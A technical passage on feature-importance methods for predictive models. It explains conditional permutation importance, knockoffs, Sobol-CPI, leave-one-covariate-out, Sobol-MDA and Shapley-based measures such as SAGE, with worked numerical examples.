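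Many real features violate the assumption that residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features. If weight varies more among tall people than among short ones, a short person can receive a residual that only a tall person could have. The problem is worse for a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 or 0. A row with a prediction of 0.9 might receive a residual of −0.2, giving a value of 0.7, which is neither yes nor no.

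### Modeling how the features vary together

The analyst can also fit a probability model to the features and draw new values from it. Burk and colleagues' package includes several such samplers. The simplest treats the features as jointly normal and needs only their means, variances and covariances. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8 and the second equals $x_2$, the sampler draws the first from a normal distribution with mean $0.8x_2$ and variance 0.36. This sampler is fast, but it can't handle categorical features.

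An adversarial random forest can redraw a feature conditionally on the others. The algorithm starts with a synthetic table in which each column's values are drawn from the data independently of the other columns, and it trains a forest to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones. It then generates better synthetic rows from within the forest's final groups and trains a new forest, repeating until the forest can no longer distinguish the two. By then the features are nearly independent within each group. To redraw a feature, the sampler picks a group that fits the row's other values and draws a new value from that group. Burk and colleagues used this method to redraw the body masses of three penguins, given features such as island and bill length, and the masses changed from 3,750, 4,200 and 4,650 grams to 4,298, 3,850 and 3,989 grams. The method requires more computing time and memory.

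Knockoffs come from research on feature selection. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that keeps the feature's dependence on the other features but carries no further information about the target. The analyst makes copies of all features together, without using the target. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged. Conditional importance doesn't need such a strict condition, because it replaces one feature at a time.

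### Why the score is twice the total Sobol index

Suppose the model is the best predictor $m$ under squared error, and the sampler is exact. The target is then $Y = m(X) + e$, where the error $e$ averages zero for any values of the features. After the redraw, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - m(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))^2] = \mathbb{E}[e^2] + \mathbb{E}[(m(X_j, X_{-j}) - m(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))^2].$$

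There is no cross term, because the new value was drawn without reference to $e$. The baseline loss is $\mathbb{E}[e^2]$, so the last term is the score. With the other features held fixed, $m(X_j, X_{-j})$ and $m(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})$ are two independent draws from the same distribution, and their average squared difference is twice its variance:

$$\text{CFI}_j = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})] = 2\psi_j$$

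The average variance is the total Sobol index $\psi_j$, because $m_{-j}(X_{-j})$ is the mean of $m(X)$ given the other features. As with ordinary shuffling, the factor of two appears because the model uses the replacement as if it were the real value.

In the four-feature example, $x_1$ has a coefficient of 2, and its variance given $x_2$ is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Its total Sobol index is therefore $2^2 \times 0.36 = 1.44$, and its ideal conditional importance is twice that, 2.88. Burk and colleagues computed the scores for a random forest, using a single set of normal knockoffs as the replacement values.

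| Feature | Ideal permutation importance | Ideal conditional importance | Forest with knockoffs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 8 | 2.88 | 3.06 | 0.10 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 2 | 1.87 | 0.06 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

The biggest improvement is for $x_2$, which has no effect on the target. Ordinary shuffling gave it a score of 0.152 in a similar forest, while its score with knockoffs is too small to distinguish from zero.

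The score of 3.06 for $x_1$ is slightly above the ideal of 2.88, although forests' scores are usually too low in this example. The difference could be due to chance or to the knockoffs. A knockoff doesn't have to be independent of the original feature given the other features, and software usually makes the two as different as the definition allows. For $x_1$, the mean squared difference between them can then be 0.8, compared with 0.72 for an independent draw, which raises the ideal score to 3.2. The factor of two is therefore exact for independent draws but not for every valid knockoff.

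Dividing the score by two gives the total Sobol index, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a more general correction, which they call Sobol-CPI. For each row, the analyst draws $K$ replacement values, averages the model's $K$ predictions and only then computes the loss. The average prediction approaches $m_{-j}(X_{-j})$ as $K$ grows, so it imitates a model that never had the feature, without any retraining. With a finite $K$ and squared error, the uncorrected score approaches

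$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)\psi_j,$$

because the average of $K$ predictions still varies around its mean with $1/K$ of the original variance. The analyst multiplies by $K/(K+1)$ to remove the excess. For $x_1$, the uncorrected score would be 2.88 with one draw, 1.8 with four and 1.45 with a hundred, and the correction turns each into 1.44. Averaging the losses of many separate shuffles doesn't have this effect, since each shuffle still adds its full variance to the loss.

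Reyero Lobo and colleagues say their result corrects a theorem by Hooker and colleagues, which had equated conditional importance with the increase in loss after dropping the feature and retraining. In the ideal case, conditional importance is twice that increase, so the two measures rank features the same way.

### When the model or the sampler is wrong

In practice, both the model and the sampler contain errors. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the score of a feature with no conditional association still approaches zero if either the model or the sampler is right, a property they call double robustness.

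Redrawing an irrelevant feature leaves the expected loss of any model unchanged, even a bad one, as long as the sampler is correct. The loss also stays the same with an incorrect sampler if the model is correct, because the model then ignores the feature and its predictions don't depend on the values drawn.

For a model to be "right" in the sense that Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume, its predictions must stop depending on the irrelevant feature as the training data grow. This must hold at every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. The cancelling model $x_1 - x_2$ from the previous section fails this condition, although no model predicts better on real rows. Scoring such a model correctly requires an almost exact sampler. If the model is $10(x_1 - x_2)$ and the errors in the redrawn values of $x_1$ have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the score is $10^2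 \times 0.1^2 = 1$, as large as the variance of the feature.

To see how often ordinary models meet the condition, Reyero Lobo and colleagues trained a range of them on 800 rows where the target was $x_1^2$ plus noise and $x_2$ was irrelevant, then shuffled $x_2$ without restriction. Among the models able to learn the curve, the score of $x_2$ was close to zero at correlations of up to 0.9, although support vector regression and a nearest-neighbor method depended slightly on $x_2$ at the highest correlation. This result isn't guaranteed, since the forest in the four-feature example gave the irrelevant $x_2$ a score of 0.152. Reyero Lobo and colleagues advise against relying on it with finite data and recommend a conditional sampler.

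The guarantee covers only irrelevant features. In the four-feature example, a perfect model with unrestricted shuffling correctly gives $x_2$ a score of zero, but gives $x_1$ a score of 8 instead of 2.88. Measuring the importance of a relevant feature requires both a good model and a good sampler.

When the model and the sampler are both fairly good, their errors partly cancel. In a linear model with normal features, the main error in an irrelevant feature's score is roughly the square of its wrongly learned coefficient times the square of the sampler's error. Each square shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training rows, so their product shrinks as $1/n^2$. With ten times as many rows, the expected error falls to about a hundredth, compared with a tenth for LOCO, which retrains the model without the feature.

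The main experiment used 50 normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbors. The target was $x_0x_1$ when $x_2$ was positive and $2x_3x_4$ when it was negative. Reyero Lobo and colleagues predicted it with an ensemble of forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and a lasso, which is a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The sampler used only a lasso with shuffled residuals. Sobol-CPI and LOCO both approached the true index of 0.32 for $x_0$. For irrelevant features, Sobol-CPI stayed close to zero, while LOCO varied more from run to run. In a related experiment, using more draws per row made the scores of relevant features slightly more accurate and those of irrelevant features slightly less accurate. It is therefore better to use one draw to find which features matter and many draws to measure how much they matter.

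They also used five real datasets, including 569 breast tumor samples with 30 measurements each. Since nobody knows which real features are irrelevant, they added an artificial one, made from the original features plus independent noise. Sobol-CPI gave it almost no importance on any dataset, however strongly it was correlated with the rest. Ordinary permutation importance usually did too, except in neural networks at high correlations.

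These tests use data that suit residual shuffling. Normally distributed features satisfy its assumption exactly, and so does an artificial feature built as a function of the others plus noise. The tests show that the method works when its assumption holds, and that a simple sampler can be enough even if the target is hard to predict. They provide much less evidence about categorical features or features with uneven noise.

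### Transforming the features first

Residual shuffling can produce values outside a feature's possible range, because it adds one observation's residual to another observation's prediction. Borgonovo and colleagues address this weakness. In their example, two features are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Residual shuffling keeps the new points much closer to the data than an unrestricted shuffle does, but some still fall outside the 0-to-1 range.

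Their solution is to shuffle the residuals on a different scale:

1. Replace each feature's values with the normal values of the same rank. The median becomes 0, for example, and the value that exceeds 97.5% of the others becomes 1.96.
2. Predict the transformed feature from the other transformed features with a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale by rank.

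The new values then always lie between the feature's lowest and highest observed values. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that these values follow the right distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly normal after the first step. They also propose making knockoffs on the transformed scale, under the same condition.

They tested both methods on the ten-feature simulation by Hooker and colleagues, in which unrestricted shuffling overstated the correlated pair's importance in forests. With a correlation of 0.9, the restricted scores of a linear regression and a neural network nearly matched the ideal ones, even for the correlated pair. The forest's scores also moved towards the ideal but varied more. The simulated features had exactly the Gaussian copula that the proof assumes, so this test was favorable too.

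The Boston Housing data are a harder case. Restricted shuffling, which here means shuffling the residuals after the transformation, cut the linear regression's score for large-lot zoning from about 220 to 0.72. The regression's two most important features were then highway access and the property tax rate, the same two as for the neural network. Unrestricted shuffling kept the network's leading features the same but inflated their scores, by about 300% for highway access. The forest relied most on the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms.

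Knockoffs reduced the score for large-lot zoning only to 54. For an accurate model, valid knockoffs can at most double the score from independent draws, so the 75-fold gap between 54 and 0.72 suggests that at least one of the two methods still created unrealistic rows. The share of large-lot land is zero in most districts, and no rank transformation can turn so many equal values into a normal distribution. The true scores are unknown, so 0.72 can't be confirmed, but the results show that the score of 220 depended almost entirely on how the feature was shuffled. They also show that small flaws in a sampler can have large effects on a model with products of features.

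The same regression produced implausible SHAP values, because the standard way of computing them also combines values from different rows. The model predicted 6.0 thousand dollars for one house, yet that house's property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. Some of the SHAP values for highway access were as low as −400. These contributions offset one another when added up, so the problem isn't visible in the prediction.

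Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two indices based on accumulated local effects, a method that avoids large replacements. The analyst divides a feature's range into short intervals and, for the rows in each interval, moves the feature from the lower end to the upper end and records how the prediction changes. Both indices did worse than the conditional scores. One is half the average squared change, and in the ten-feature simulation its values and ranking were far from the ideal ones. Its size depends on the width of the intervals. With $K$ equal intervals over a range of 1, a linear effect $\beta$ gives only $\beta^2/(2K^2)$, so using ten intervals instead of five would cut the index to a quarter for the same model.

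The other index divides each change by the interval's width before squaring, so it averages squared slopes. It gave the correlated pair the same importance as the three independent features with equal coefficients. This reasonably describes how strongly the model responds to each feature, but it does not measure each feature's unique information.

### Near-duplicates and the features to hold fixed

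Even an ideal conditional score is low for a feature with a close substitute, as is the total Sobol index. In the four-feature example, raising the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0.8 to 0.99 would lower the ideal score of $x_1$ from 2.88 to 0.16. If the target depended on both features, an analyst who dropped both because of their low scores would lose nearly all the information they share.

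Ewald and colleagues simulated a case of this kind with 10,000 rows. The target was $x_4 + x_5 + x_4x_5$ plus a little noise, and $x_3$ typically differed from $x_4$ by only about 0.1. Conditional importance identified only $x_5$ as relevant. The feature $x_4$ is also relevant, since it appears in the equation and $x_3$ doesn't determine it exactly, but its ideal conditional score is 0.04, compared with 4.02 for $x_5$. The ideal permutation score for $x_4$ is 4.04.

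Permutation importance isn't a safe substitute, because it can make useless features look relevant. In the same simulation, a linear regression with products of features learned the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ for two useless features whose effects cancel out. Ordinary shuffling made both look relevant, while conditional importance assigned no importance to either.

One way to deal with near-duplicates is to redraw them together as a group, given the features outside the group. Another is to hold only some of the other features fixed, which Burk and colleagues call relative feature importance. Debeer and Strobl describe a company that already uses one screening test for a disease and has developed two new ones, A and B, but can add only one. If A and B measure much the same thing, both have low scores when everything else is held fixed. The company should instead redraw each new test's values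 given the established test alone.

Holding fewer features fixed means the redraw breaks the feature's links with those left out, so it can create unrealistic rows again. With nothing held fixed, relative importance is the same as permutation importance. For the company's question, it would be safer to train one model on the established test and A, and another on the established test and B. Full conditional importance then holds only the established test fixed, and no row combines incompatible values of A and B.

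### Why some assumption is unavoidable

All these samplers rely on an assumption, such as similar rows within a cell, independent noise or a Gaussian copula. A more flexible sampler relaxes the assumption but needs more data, and no sampler can do without one. Shah and Peters (2020), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved this for tests of whether a feature has any conditional association with the target. Suppose the data are continuous, and a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every possible distribution in which the feature is irrelevant. Then it also detects a relevant feature at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising the alarm at random, however strong the association and however many rows there are.

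A continuous feature can contain information in decimal places too fine for any finite dataset to reveal. Even if $x_1$ seems to improve a prediction, the value of $x_1$ could be encoded in the distant decimals of $x_2$, and then $x_1$ would add nothing beyond $x_2$. No analyst expects this of real measurements, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how the features relate.

The analyst can at least partly check a sampler's assumptions by training a classifier to tell redrawn rows from real ones and testing it on held-out data. If the classifier succeeds, the sampler has produced rows unlike the data, and the scores may again reflect extrapolation. If it fails, the sampler could still be wrong in ways the classifier missed, so it is worth computing the scores with a second sampler that makes different assumptions. On the housing data, that comparison revealed the gap between 0.72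 and 54.

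## Removing a feature and refitting, and sharing credit by Shapley values

The accuracy of conditional importance depends on how well the procedure redraws the feature. An analyst can avoid redrawing by deleting the feature's column and retraining the model. The original and retrained models then make predictions only for real combinations of values, so the importance score doesn't depend on how either model behaves where there are no data.

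### Leaving one feature out

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2018) proposed leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression*. It works with any learner:

1. Split the rows into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train a model on the training rows with all the features.
3. Delete the column of feature $j$ and train a second model on the same rows with the same procedure.
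4. Compute both models' losses on each held-out row, and subtract the full model's loss from the other.
5. Average the differences over the held-out rows.

If $f$ is the full model and $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$, the score is

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, f(X))].$$

Lei and colleagues used the absolute error and took the median of the differences instead of the mean, according to mlr-org's tutorial for the R package by Burk and colleagues. A few very large errors can't distort a median. But if a feature matters a great deal for a tenth of the patients and not at all for the rest, the median can be zero, whereas the mean would show that the feature matters.

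If the two models are the best possible ones, $m$ and $m_{-j}$, the mean version is the total Sobol index $\psi_j$ by definition. Under squared error, conditional importance is twice $\psi_j$ because the redrawn value adds its own variation to the prediction. A retrained model receives no replacement value and predicts the average over the values the missing feature could plausibly have.

In the four-feature example, where $y = 2x_1 + x_3 + \varepsilon$ and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation 0.8, the ideal LOCO scores are therefore 1.44 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_3$.

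Williamson and colleagues extended the method in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*. Their version removes any set of features $s$ and works with many measures of accuracy:

$$\psi_s = V(m) - V(m_{-s})$$

Here $V$ is a measure for which higher is better, such as R² or the share of correct classifications, and $m_{-s}$ is the best predictor that doesn't use the features in $s$. Their software approximates the two best predictors with an ensemble of many kinds of models. The analyst can also reverse the comparison by training a model on a single feature and measuring how much better it predicts than a constant. In the example, this leave-in score would ideally be 4 for $x_1$ and 2.56 for $x_2$, because $x_2$ is a good substitute when $x_1$ is missing. Burk and colleagues consider leaving in one feature rarely useful, since simpler methods can measure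 a marginal association, but they see more use in leaving in a whole group.

### Scores for the four-feature example

Burk and colleagues computed LOCO for a random forest on the four-feature data and reported 0.753 for $x_1$ and 0.498 for $x_3$. These scores are medians, which is why they are well below the ideal values of 1.44 and 1. The package's source code, in *Williamson's Variable Importance Measure (WVIM)*, shows that the option they chose takes the median of the row-by-row differences by default.

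Squared differences include many small values and a few large ones, so their median is far below their mean. For the ideal models, the difference in squared error for $x_1$ has a mean of 1.44 but a median of about 0.64.

| Feature | Ideal mean | Ideal median | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.753 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.0023 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0.44 | 0.498 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.0041 |

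The forest's scores for the two useful features are therefore slightly too high rather than far too low. The interval the software printed for $x_1$ runs from 1.05 to 1.29 and doesn't contain the score. According to the code in *R/utils-importance.R*, the interval comes from a Wilcoxon test, which estimates a different midpoint, the median of the averages of all pairs of differences. For the ideal models, that midpoint is about 1.

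The mlr-org tutorial shows how much the choice between median and mean matters within a single run. With 2,000 rows, a correlation of 0.7 and absolute error, $x_1$ had a median of 0.81 and a mean of 0.97, and $x_3$ had a median of 0.52 and a mean of 0.61. The means are close to the ideal values of 0.99 and 0.65. An analyst who wants to estimate the total Sobol index needs to use squared error and the mean.

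### Shuffling the feature before retraining

The two useless features have small positive scores in the table. In the tutorial, their mean scores were 0.041 for $x_2$ and 0.043 for $x_4$, several times their standard errors. Correlation can't be the reason, because $x_4$ is independent of everything else.

The likely cause is a default setting that limits the number of features the forest considers at each split to the square root of the total, rounded down. With four features, a tree chooses the better of two drawn at random, but with three, only one is drawn. Removing any column, even a useless one, therefore makes the trees more random and the forest less accurate. This would also help to explain why the scores of $x_1$ and $x_3$ are too high.

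An analyst can keep the number of columns the same by shuffling the feature instead of deleting it:

1. Shuffle the feature's column in the training rows and train a new model on the altered table.
2. Shuffle the same column in the held-out rows and compute the new model's loss.
3. Subtract the original model's loss.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles, training a new model each time, and average the results.

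Unlike permutation importance, refitting after shuffling a column doesn't require the model to extrapolate, because the new model learns from rows with the same unusual combinations it is later tested on. The best model for the altered table ignores the shuffled column, so the ideal score is the total Sobol index, without a factor of two.

If a feature is independent of both the target and the other features, shuffling it produces a table with the same distribution as the original. The two models then have the same expected loss, so the feature's expected score is zero for any learner and any settings. This guarantee doesn't cover $x_2$, which is useless but correlated with $x_1$. Redrawing the column conditionally on the others before retraining would extend the guarantee to such features, but that again requires a good sampler.

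*Using machine learning to predict individual patient toxicities from cancer treatments* applies shuffle-and-retrain to boosted decision trees, repeating it in each round of cross-validation. The stated reason for retraining is that ordinary permutation favors predictors that are correlated with others or have many categories.

A more general problem with comparing models of different sizes is that extra columns can improve accuracy even if they contain only noise. In *Getting Better from Worse*, Mentch and Zhou (2020) added randomly generated features to the data before growing trees. This sometimes improved prediction on new rows dramatically, and in some cases the model beat an optimally tuned random forest. They conclude that importance measures based on gains in accuracy may be deeply flawed, because pure noise can routinely appear statistically significant. The gain in accuracy is real,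 but it comes from the noise columns' effect on training, not from any information in them. Shuffle-and-retrain avoids this error for an independent noise column because it replaces that column with another of the same kind.

### Errors that don't cancel

Training two models also introduces two separate errors. For given models $\hat m$ and $\hat m_{-j}$, the expected score under squared error is

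$$\psi_j + \mathbb{E}[(m_{-j}(X_{-j}) - \hat m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2] - \mathbb{E}[(m(X) - \hat m(X))^2].$$

The last two terms measure how far each trained model is from the best one. If they are equal, they cancel and the score is right. A worthless feature scores 0.05 if the reduced model's error is 0.30 and the full model's is 0.25, and −0.05 if the errors are swapped.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues give two reasons why the two models' errors usually differ. First, training involves chance, and a complex model can reach many different solutions with different errors. Second, the models have different numbers of features, which affects how much error a limited training set causes. LOCO needs both models to be accurate, so it lacks the double robustness of conditional importance, which needs only the model or the sampler to be right.

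Every feature's score also uses the same full model. If that model turned out badly, all the scores are too low, and training the reduced models more often won't correct this.

The errors of flexible models have a limited effect because they enter the loss squared. If a model's predictions are typically 0.1 away from the best ones, its loss is only 0.01 above the minimum. Williamson and colleagues used this to show that their estimates and confidence intervals need no further correction if this typical distance shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The squared distance then shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which chance error in a test set shrinks, and becomes negligible by comparison.

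Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, doubt that modern models meet this condition. They cite results that the error of large neural networks with $d$ features typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and that random forests behave similarly. At a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, halving the error takes 16 times as many rows. At $n^{-1/12}$, which is $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ for ten features, it takes 4,096 times as many. Paillard and colleagues consider it unlikely that any simpler structure underlying the data would speed up learning enough to meet the condition. In their analysis, the trained models' error is then the main source of error in the score.

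They therefore recommend averaging the predictions of several models and scoring the combined model. Averaging the separate models' scores reduces random variation but leaves the models' average error unchanged. Suppose one model's prediction for a row is 1 too high and another's is 1 too low. Each has a squared error of 1, so their average squared error is 1, but the average of their predictions is exactly right.

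LOCO already requires a lot of computation, and these remedies add to it. It trains one model per feature in addition to the full model, and Burk and colleagues recommend several refits for learners that depend on a random seed. Their package trains 30 models per feature by default, which means 600 reduced models for 20 features.

### Removing a feature from a trained forest

For random forests, Bénard and colleagues found a way to remove a feature without retraining. Their method, Sobol-MDA, changes how the existing trees make predictions:

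1. Send each out-of-bag row down a tree as usual until it reaches a split on feature $j$.
2. At that split, send the row down both branches. The row can therefore end in several of the tree's final groups.
3. Find the training rows that fall into all of these groups when the analyst ignores feature $j$ in the same way.
4. Predict the average target of those training rows, and average the predictions over the trees for which the row is out-of-bag.
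5. Subtract the original forest's out-of-bag error from the new one, and divide the difference by the target's variance.

Suppose a tree first splits on $x_1$, then splits $x_2$ at 0.3 on the left branch and at 0.6 on the right. To remove $x_1$, the analyst projects the tree's rectangles onto the $x_2$ axis. A row with $x_2 = 0.4$ goes down both branches and ends in the group above 0.3 on the left and the group below 0.6 on the right. Its prediction is the average target of all training rows with $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.6, whatever their $x_1$.

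No row receives an artificial value, so the method avoids extrapolation. Bénard and colleagues proved that the score approaches the total Sobol index, as a share of the target's variance, as the data grows. In the four-feature example, the ideal scores are 1.44/5.04, or 0.29, for $x_1$ and 0.20 for $x_3$. Sobol-MDA did better than the existing forest measures in Bénard and colleagues' experiments with simulated and real data.

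The method works only for tree-based models. In a small dataset, it may also overstate the importance of a dominant feature, because the trees' other splits were chosen while that feature was available. A tree that splits almost entirely on $x_1$ has few splits on $x_2$, whereas a tree retrained without $x_1$ would have more.

### Features with close substitutes

Like conditional importance, LOCO gives a feature with a close substitute a score near zero. Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Removing either one raises the mean squared error by only 0.02, but removing both raises it by 3.98, the entire variance of the target.

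The bike-rental data may contain a milder case. Ewald and colleagues found temperature and season among the six most important features by both permutation importance and LOCO. Temperature and season share some information, though, so a model trained without one can partly rely on the other.

The simplest fix is to remove related features together and retrain once. In the four-feature example, removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a group has an ideal score of 4. Their separate scores are 1.44 and 0, so the remaining 2.56 comes from information that either feature could supply. A group's score doesn't show which member matters, and it depends on how the analyst forms the groups, so it is best to choose them before seeing any scores. Grouping also reduces retraining, since each group needs only one new model.

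Verdinelli and Wasserman propose a different repair in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2024). They calculate how important the feature would be if it were independent of the others but the relation between features and target stayed the same:

$$\psi_j^{0} = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(m(X_j', X_{-j}) \mid X_{-j})]$$

Here $X_j'$ follows the feature's marginal distribution and is independent of $X_{-j}$. This quantity is the marginal total Sobol index, the second of the three terms that Bénard and colleagues found in the forest's permutation score. In a linear model it equals $\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$, so $x_1$ scores 4, $x_2$ scores 0 and $x_3$ scores 1, whatever the correlation.

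However, the formula again needs predictions for combinations that may not occur in the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies and the target equals both, the predictors $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ are all perfect, but they give $x_1$ a decorrelated importance of 1, 0 and 0.25, respectively. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that the quantity is hard to estimate without assumptions. They use models that assume part of the relation's form, for example that the feature has a linear effect while the others can have any effect. The assumed form then determines the predictions where there are no data, so the score is unreliable if the assumption is wrong.

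In a linear model, an analyst can get a similar result by dividing the LOCO score by the feature's remaining variance once the other features are known. For $x_1$, this gives 1.44/0.36 = 4, the squared coefficient. But when features are near-copies of each other, the divisor is almost zero, so small errors in the LOCO score become large errors in the result.

### Averaging over all subsets

LOCO credits a feature only for what it adds when all the others are present, and the leave-in score credits it for what it achieves alone. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), also covers every case in which only some of the others are present. It uses Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and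 the payoff is the reduction in the model's loss.

Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which the loss falls below that of a constant prediction when the model knows only the features in the set $S$. The SAGE value of feature $j$ is

$$\text{SAGE}_j = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)],$$

where $P$ is the set of all $p$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the gain from adding feature $j$ to the set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The formula therefore reveals the features to the model one at a time, notes how much the loss falls when feature $j$ arrives, and averages this over all orders.

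As with Shapley values for single predictions, the analyst averages the model's predictions over possible values of the unknown features. Marginal SAGE draws these values without regard to the known features, and conditional SAGE draws them given the known features.

We can work this out by hand using only the first two features of the running example. Suppose the target is $2x_1$ plus noise, both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the model is exactly $2x_1$.

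| Features known | Fall in loss, marginal version | Fall in loss, conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 4 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2.56 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. In the marginal version, $x_1$ averages zero whatever $x_2$ is, so the prediction is always 0 and the loss doesn't fall. In the conditional version, the average of $2x_1$ given $x_2$ is $1.6x_2$, so the prediction is $1.6x_2$ and the loss falls by $1.6^2 = 2.56$.

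The two features can be added in either order. If $x_1$ comes first, it lowers the loss by 4 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first in the conditional version, it lowers the loss by 2.56 and $x_1$ lowers it by the remaining 1.44. The conditional SAGE value of $x_1$ is therefore $(4 + 1.44)/2 = 2.72$, and that of $x_2$ is $(0 + 2.56)/2 = 1.28$. The marginal values are 4 and 0. With two features and the best possible model, each feature's conditional SAGE value is the average of its LOCO score and its leave-in score.

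With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, which is too many to evaluate, so Burk and colleagues approximate the average with randomly chosen orders. With 100 orders, they would evaluate 2,001 sets. If the table has 1,000 rows and the program averages over 100 sampled values for each row, that takes about 200 million predictions. Permutation importance with ten shuffles per feature takes 201,000 predictions on the same table.

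The results can also depend on the software. When Burk and colleagues compared packages on the bike-rental data, the original Python implementation gave marginal SAGE scores with a different pattern from the other two packages' scores. For conditional SAGE, two packages disagreed about the year and working-day features. Burk and colleagues attribute this mostly to samplers that treat such categorical features as normally distributed numbers.

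### What it means that the scores add up

Unlike permutation scores and total Sobol indices, SAGE values add up to the total reduction in loss, so an analyst can present them as shares of the model's performance. In the two-coin example, where each coin's total Sobol index equals the target's entire variance of ¼, SAGE gives each coin ⅛. Conditional SAGE also splits credit between features that can substitute for each other. If two features are exact copies and either one predicts the target perfectly, each has a LOCO score of zero but gets half of the total SAGE credit.

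Paillard and colleagues describe SAGE as a way to find all the features linked to the outcome, which fits the conditional score of 1.28 for $x_2$. This can help researchers who want a list of everything related to a disease. But they can't tell from the score whether a feature is useful in its own right or only stands in for another, because the score mixes marginal and conditional association.

Verdinelli and Wasserman return to this problem in *Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO* (2024), where they reject the claim that Shapley values remove the effect of correlation. A Shapley value averages comparisons between models with and without the feature, and correlation affects most of these comparisons just as it affects LOCO. They also question whether axioms for dividing a payoff among players are suitable for measuring feature importance, and they propose more statistical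 ones.

An example with copies supports their doubt. Suppose the target is $x_1 + 0.8x_3$, with independent features of variance 1. Their conditional SAGE values are 1 and 0.64. Adding an exact copy of $x_1$ to the table doesn't change the relation between $x_1$ and the target, but $x_1$ and its copy now get 0.5 each, and $x_3$ moves into first place. With five identical columns of $x_1$ in total, each gets 0.2.

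Marginal SAGE doesn't necessarily share credit between copies of a feature, because it depends on which copy the model uses. It can also have the same extrapolation problem as permutation importance. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, the target equals both, and the model is $11x_1 - 10x_2$. The model predicts every real row correctly. But given only $x_1$, it predicts $11x_1$ and has a loss of 100, and given only $x_2$, it predicts $-10x_2$ and has a loss of 121. The marginal SAGE values are 11 for $x_1$ and −10 for $x_2$. They add up to the correct total of 1, although neither makes sense, so a correct total isn't evidence that the individual scores are right.

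Verdinelli and Wasserman don't claim to have solved the problem of correlated features. They call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because removing its effect introduces other biases, and they recommend a slightly modified version of LOCO. This is a reasonable choice for an analyst who wants to know what a feature adds to the rest, since the LOCO score has a clear meaning even when it is low. SAGE is more useful for describing how a model's total performance is divided among its features, as long as readers understand that each feature's share depends on which other features are included.

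### Shapley values without artificial rows

Williamson and Feng (2020) avoid artificial rows by retraining. In their measure, SPVIM (Shapley population variable importance measure), $v(S)$ is the predictive accuracy of the best model trained on the features in $S$ alone. In the two-feature example, a model trained only on $x_2$ would learn to predict $1.6x_2$, so the ideal scores are 2.72 and 1.28, the same as for conditional SAGE. This method needs no sampler, but every subset requires a new model, so the software trains models for only some subsets and estimates the Shapley values from those.

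In *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data* (2022), Mase, Owen and Seiler propose cohort Shapley, which explains the prediction for a single row using only observed rows. For a given set of features, the analyst averages the predictions for all rows that resemble the row in question on those features. These rows are called the cohort. Adding a feature to the set narrows the cohort, and the feature's credit is the resulting change in the average prediction, averaged over all orders of adding the features.

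Suppose a lending model uses only the applicant's district and predicts an 80% chance of repayment in the north and 40% in the south. Of 50 applicants from group A, 40 live in the north, and of 50 from group B, 40 live in the south. The average prediction is 60% for all 100 applicants, 40% for the south, 48% for group B and 40% for members of group B in the south. For an applicant from group B who lives in the south, each feature's Shapley value is the average of its effect when added first and when added second. District therefore gets $(-20 - 8)/2 = -14$ points, and group membership gets $(-12 + 0)/2 = -6$. Together they account for the 20-point difference between this applicant's prediction and the average.

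Group membership gets credit because it is associated with the district, even though the model never uses it. Mase, Owen and Seiler consider this essential for studying fairness, but it misleads an analyst who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

The analyst must also decide what counts as similar for a continuous feature such as income, and a wider or narrower range can change the scores. With many features, the cohort may soon contain only the row itself. Any feature added after that gets no credit, however much the model depends on it.

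## Testing whether an importance exceeds chance

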